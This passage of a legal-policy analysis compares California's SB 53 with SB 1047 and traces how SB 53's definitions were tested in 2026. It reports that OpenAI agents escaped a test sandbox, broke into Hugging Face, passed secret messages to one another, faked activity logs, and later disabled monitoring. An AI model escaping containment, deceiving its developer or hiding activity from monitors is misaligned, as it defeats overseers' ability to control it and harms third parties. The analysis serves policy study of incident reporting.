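SB 53 makes clear that the stolen money in the earlier fraud example can count, because the bill refers to "loss of" property and lists theft by false pretence. But the words "single incident" bring back the question of whether many small frauds can be added together. If the agent stole $1.2 billion in 120,000 separate frauds, the July draft would have covered that as a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the enacted text, a defence lawyer could argue that these were 120,000 incidents of $10,000 each.

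### From reasonable care to a company's own framework

SB 53's duties are about writing, publishing and keeping promises. The act does not require anyone to take reasonable care. The phrase "due care" appears in the findings at the start of the act, where legislators wrote that safety "will depend in part on" developers exercising it.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes when a model reaches a threshold, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. With each new model, it must publish a summary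 of its risk assessments and their results.

The company must also "comply with" the framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks its own published rules, even if nobody is hurt.

Much of SB 1047's vagueness has moved into these documents:

| Question | Who answers it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| When is a model dangerous enough to need precautions? | The company, by setting its own thresholds |
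| Which precautions are adequate? | The company |
| Which standards and best practices matter? | The company, which must describe how it incorporates them |
| When has it changed a model enough to owe a new report? | The company |
| Was a false statement excusable? | A court, which asks whether it was in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" |
| Did the model "materially" contribute to the harm? | A court |

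Companies can look up their obligations in documents they wrote themselves, which makes compliance more predictable. But this also rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises to run a specified biology test before every release and to delay if the model fails, while a second promises to "consider appropriate evaluations". If both skip the test, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. The committee acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

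Some pressures work the other way. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks, and the law protects an employee who knows that her company has broken its own rules and reports it. Nobody knew in September 2025 how strong those pressures would be.

In the earlier example of the $700 million attack on a water system, the developer's liability under SB 1047 would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. The attack falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because the damage is under $1 billion and the criminals were apparently in charge. The state could penalize the company only if it had not followed its own framework, and could collect at most $1 million per violation.

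The victims could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 doesn't replace California's ordinary injury law. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that the act creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. If a company had ignored its own framework, the victims could use that as evidence.

### Would SB 53 have survived the veto message?

Newsom signed a law that shares most of the features he had objected to in SB 1047:

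| Objection in the 2024 veto message | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The bill went by cost and computing power, not actual risks | Keeps the same compute threshold and adds company revenue |
| Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous | Leaves out small models, and specialised models of any size |
| The bill ignored whether people used AI in high-risk settings | Ignores it too |
| It applied strict standards to basic functions | Also applies whatever the model is used for, but with much lighter duties |
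| No empirical analysis informed it | Followed the working group's report, with a yearly review to come |

SB 53 is further from the veto message on specialised models than SB 1047 was. SB 1047 did not require a model to be general, so it would have covered a large enough biology model. The drug company in the table above falls outside SB 53 because its model does only one thing. The legislators acknowledged a gap, at least for small models, writing in the findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that more legislation might then be necessary.

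Newsom could have defended signing SB 53 by noting that the working group had said compute might do as a first filter, and that a crude filter does less damage when the companies it wrongly catches only have to publish some documents. That view is sensible and may well have been his. But it doesn't reconcile signing SB 53 with the warning in his SB 1047 veto about a "false sense of security". If supervising only the largest models would make the public feel falsely safe, SB 53 would do the same, with somewhat less supervision.

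SB 53 clearly addresses only the objection about evidence. The two bills otherwise differ in what they require of companies.

### Three criteria for changing the definitions

From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must send the Legislature yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk." The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and follow any definition in federal law as far as it fits the act's purposes.

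It must also consider three criteria that the drafters took from the working group:

- **Early determination.** Can a company tell before it trains or releases a model whether the law will apply? A company can't protect its weights during training because of a rule that it discovers it is subject to afterwards.
- **Simplicity.** How complicated is it to work out the answer? If experts disagree about how to measure something, the companies and the state will spend their time on that disagreement.
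- **Verification by outsiders.** Can anyone other than the developer check? Bommasani and colleagues pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York to show that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, most of them may decide that it doesn't.

The act does not rank these, and they pull in different directions:

| Possible test | Early? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
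| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | Only with access to computing records |
| SB 1047's cloud-price cost test | Yes, as an estimate | No, because credible prices vary | Poorly |
| Company revenue | Mostly, since it uses last year's figure | Yes | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones |
| Results on dangerous-capability tests | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can use the model |
| Number of users | No | Fairly | Partly |

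The ratings for compute, capability tests and users follow the working group's discussion, and the others are judgements based on the text of the two bills. Together, the criteria favour something close to what SB 53 already has. A test of dangerous capabilities, the nearest thing to the "actual risks" that Newsom wanted, fails the first criterion. The department could recommend one anyway, since the act calls for early and simple determinations only "if possible". It might do better to recommend two steps, in which compute would determine who has to test and the results would determine who owes the heavier duties. This would also be closest to the group's idea of a filter.

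The same criteria now guide a report that legislators don't have to act on, whereas the July draft would have required the Attorney General to follow them when writing regulations.

### Who supported SB 53 and who thought it went wrong

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. A year earlier it had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It praised Wiener for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete, and that a common rule would prevent this. Anthropic has an interest in making its rivals do what it already does, but the argument is sound as far as it goes.

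Anthropic also had three reservations. It called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models, and it thought developers should publish more about their tests and regulators should be able to update the rules. The last point was a change of emphasis, because in 2024 Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

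The positions of other big developers are less clear. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as neither supporters nor opponents. Among trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, said they would oppose it unless Wiener changed it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments, so the list may overstate how firm the opposition was.

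The three associations that wanted changes first complained that the law did too little. They argued that it should have regulated models by their risk, not by the size of their developers, and quoted the working group's warning about company-size thresholds and its example of DeepSeek. Their criticism of the $500 million revenue test had some merit, but they overstated it by writing that SB 53 covered models above the compute threshold only if the developer had that much revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. The associations also left out that the working group's warning was about "generic" thresholds. SB 53 combines revenue with compute, so it does not cover a supermarket chain with enormous revenue and a small AI project, but this does not solve the problem of a small company with a dangerous model.

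This argument is hard to weigh because some of the same groups said in 2024 that SB 1047 would crush startups, yet a law without a revenue test would have put the full set of duties on more startups.

Their remaining complaints were that the law required too much. They wrote that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should first have 60 days to correct a mistake. They also argued that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, and that sending the state regular summaries of the risks of internal models created a target for hackers. The worry about hackers is reasonable, though the act limits access to the summaries and exempts them from public records requests. The objection to the fine is weaker, because the penalty has to reflect how severe the violation was, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with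 just over $500 million in revenue.

Critics who thought SB 53 too weak could cite the committee's own list of changes since July. The bill had dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, who often do the safety testing. It had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and no longer required companies to publish assessments of models they used only internally. Committee staff noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The loss of the audits is the most serious criticism of the law, because the group had treated outside checks as a necessary complement to disclosure. SB 53 made companies publish their claims but relied mainly on their own employees and the Attorney General to check them, and the Attorney General would first have to learn that something was wrong.

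## SB 53's definitions in use since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its wording has had two serious tests since then. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, in a dispute about a sentence that OpenAI had written. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, which led to a dispute about a definition written by the Legislature.

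### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Most companies' frameworks set levels of dangerous ability and attach precautions to each level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if, roughly, it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked similarly. One threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon.

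SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, which don't have to match the act's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore set its thresholds too high to cover a disaster that kills 200 people.

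On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the accompanying safety report, called a system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its first launch to be treated that way, but said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, posting that this was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

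Within days, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without safeguards its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The framework called for these safeguards in models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction.

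The dispute therefore depended on the framework's wording. SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework but doesn't settle whose reading counts when the text is unclear. If the company's intention decides, the company can resolve every ambiguity in its own favour after the release. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, and judges are often reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule, but that reluctance makes less sense when the company facing the penalty wrote the rule.

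OpenAI's explanation may also have changed the framework, but only a material change would have triggered the duty to publish a new version with reasons within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements about compliance would probably not have helped the Midas Project much, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The difference between Altman's post and the system card also matters, because OpenAI could say that it had treated the model as High only as a precaution and had never found that it was. If that were enough to avoid the duties attached to the High level, the label would mean little. But if a precautionary label brings enforceable duties, companies have a reason not to apply it.

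The complaint is a good example of outsiders checking a framework, as supporters of disclosure had hoped they would. It was possible only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes the new text and its reasons.

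### What companies have to report

SB 53 requires frontier developers, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

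- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

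Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. A company that loses the weights of its most dangerous model to a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, by which time the report is much less useful. Late amendments limited some categories to events that result in harm, according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis.

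The thresholds are also inconsistent. A developer must file a report if an escaped agent takes over a warehouse robot and breaks a worker's wrist, but not if the agent shuts down a port for a week and costs shippers $900 million, unless the deception clause applies. The Future of Privacy Forum described loss of control as reportable when it causes "major property damage", which would have been more sensible, but the enacted clause covers only death and bodily injury.

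### Was the attack on Hugging Face a critical safety incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reported OpenAI's account of what happened next. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods.

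METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. METR and OpenAI both published reports in late August. According to a summary of the reports by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

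The investigators had limited access. They looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything like $1 billion in losses. This rules out a catastrophe, and it rules out the clause on loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control. Only the deception clause is left, and it has several conditions:

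| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | Probably, because agents faked logs. Exploiting a software flaw is less obviously deceptive |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably, if the false logs hid what the agents were doing |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably, because the test measured hacking |
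| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

SB 53's exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI gave its models a hacking test and did not ask them to falsify their records. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the filters off is designed to make models defeat security controls, and that the sandbox was one of those controls. That fairly describes the escape from the sandbox, but not the faked logs.

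It is harder to say whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. Hundreds of agents that cooperate to break out of one company and into another seem more likely to cause a billion-dollar disaster than anyone could have shown before. However, the actual damage was small, and the act names no baseline for the word "increased". If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that had long thought its models capable of such an attack could say that the incident taught it nothing new. The companies with the most alarming private expectations would then have the least to report. The Legislature probably didn't intend that, but the text doesn't rule it out.

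State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke about two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their reports, when the evidence of faked logs was not yet public. The agency kept to its position in a statement to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but in this case the company's own models were the attackers, and in the statement the agency did not address the deception clause.

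Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right about reporting. The bill's enrolled text counted a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The text did not require that anyone be hurt, and it made no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

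### What the state found out, and how

Outsiders can't tell whether any company has reported an incident. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public file reports. CalMatters (2025) noted before the act took effect that the reports are exempt from public records requests and that lawmakers may receive only redacted versions. Cal OES's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

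Large developers also send the agency confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. OpenAI may or may not have warned the state about escaping agents in its summaries.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. OpenAI then admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. SB 53 required OpenAI to report an incident only if somebody was injured or a model had deceived the company in the way the law specifies.

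A later episode fits the deception clause better than the July attack does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents weren't being tested, the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would have to argue that disabling a monitor isn't deception, or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased.

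Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrow definitions. It argues that the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so the law's reporting rules should first produce the information that policymakers need. That goal is reasonable, but it is also the best argument for defining incidents more broadly. Knowing about eighty escapes in which nobody was hurt would help lawmakers write better rules, and the state got that number by investigating.

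### Why the Attorney General used older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice.

SB 53 is a poor fit for the state's main allegations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is close to an accusation of negligence, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to test carefully. It bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, whereas the complaint challenges OpenAI's wider assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes. The two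 laws overlap most on the allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Eighty violations at $2,500 would cost a defendant $200,000, but the total could be far larger because California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each customer it reached.

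In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found in their own systems. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. That may be a good argument against suing only one company, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

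### Proposals for a wider definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make companies monitor their models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Engadget also says OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and quoted an expert who suspected that stricter rules might protect the company's lead over competitors.

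OpenAI's wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face. KQED describes another case from the same month, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The wording would not obviously cover that case, because the model evaded OpenAI's controls but apparently not GitHub's. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. It asked for companies to monitor these incidents, which is not the same as requiring them to report the incidents to the state.

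On 18 November Newsom's administration released recommendations that the Government Operations Agency had prepared with four outside experts under his September executive order. They would widen incident reporting, shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and make independent testing compulsory, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists two laws on auditors that Newsom had already signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

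The recommendations would bring new terms to argue about:

- **Emergency shutdown.** The state could halt a model if it had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the test. OpenAI learned of the July attack only after Hugging Face told it, so an order of this kind would have come too late unless the state had acted on the earlier warning signs.
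- **Recursive self-improvement.** The governor's release describes this as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A cap limited to that would be easy to avoid by keeping one engineer involved. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as government limits on using AI to design AI, which could affect much of the ordinary work at these companies.

None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

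The definition of "critical safety incident" has caused the most trouble so far, but the Department of Technology has no duty to review it. The department's first recommendations on definitions are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, concludes that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. It treats the triage of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the law for years.

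### What New York and Illinois copied

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and took SB 1047 as its model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along California's lines. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison covers the original version, and the differences from the amended one are large:

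| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties? | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| What is the main duty? | Publish a framework and follow it | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
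| How soon must they report an incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

New York's original bill also defined harm more strictly in one respect, requiring that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct and that the conduct be a "substantial factor" in it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts California's vocabulary, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". If New York's officials read the deception clause as California's did, a faster deadline won't help them learn about an attack like the one in July.

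Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, a requirement that SB 1047 included and SB 53 left out. Ziosi lists Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

Audits would help with some of the problems California has had. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have seen the irregular activity in May. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework has to interpret that framework's ambiguities, and in February would have had to choose between the Midas Project's reading and OpenAI's. Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, which is why the November recommendations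 suggest that the state might assign auditors itself.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state regulation. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

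Wiener told a conference in February that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still preferred federal regulation and had no regrets.

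SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. The voluntary agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House in September is unlikely to qualify because it isn't a law or regulation, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.
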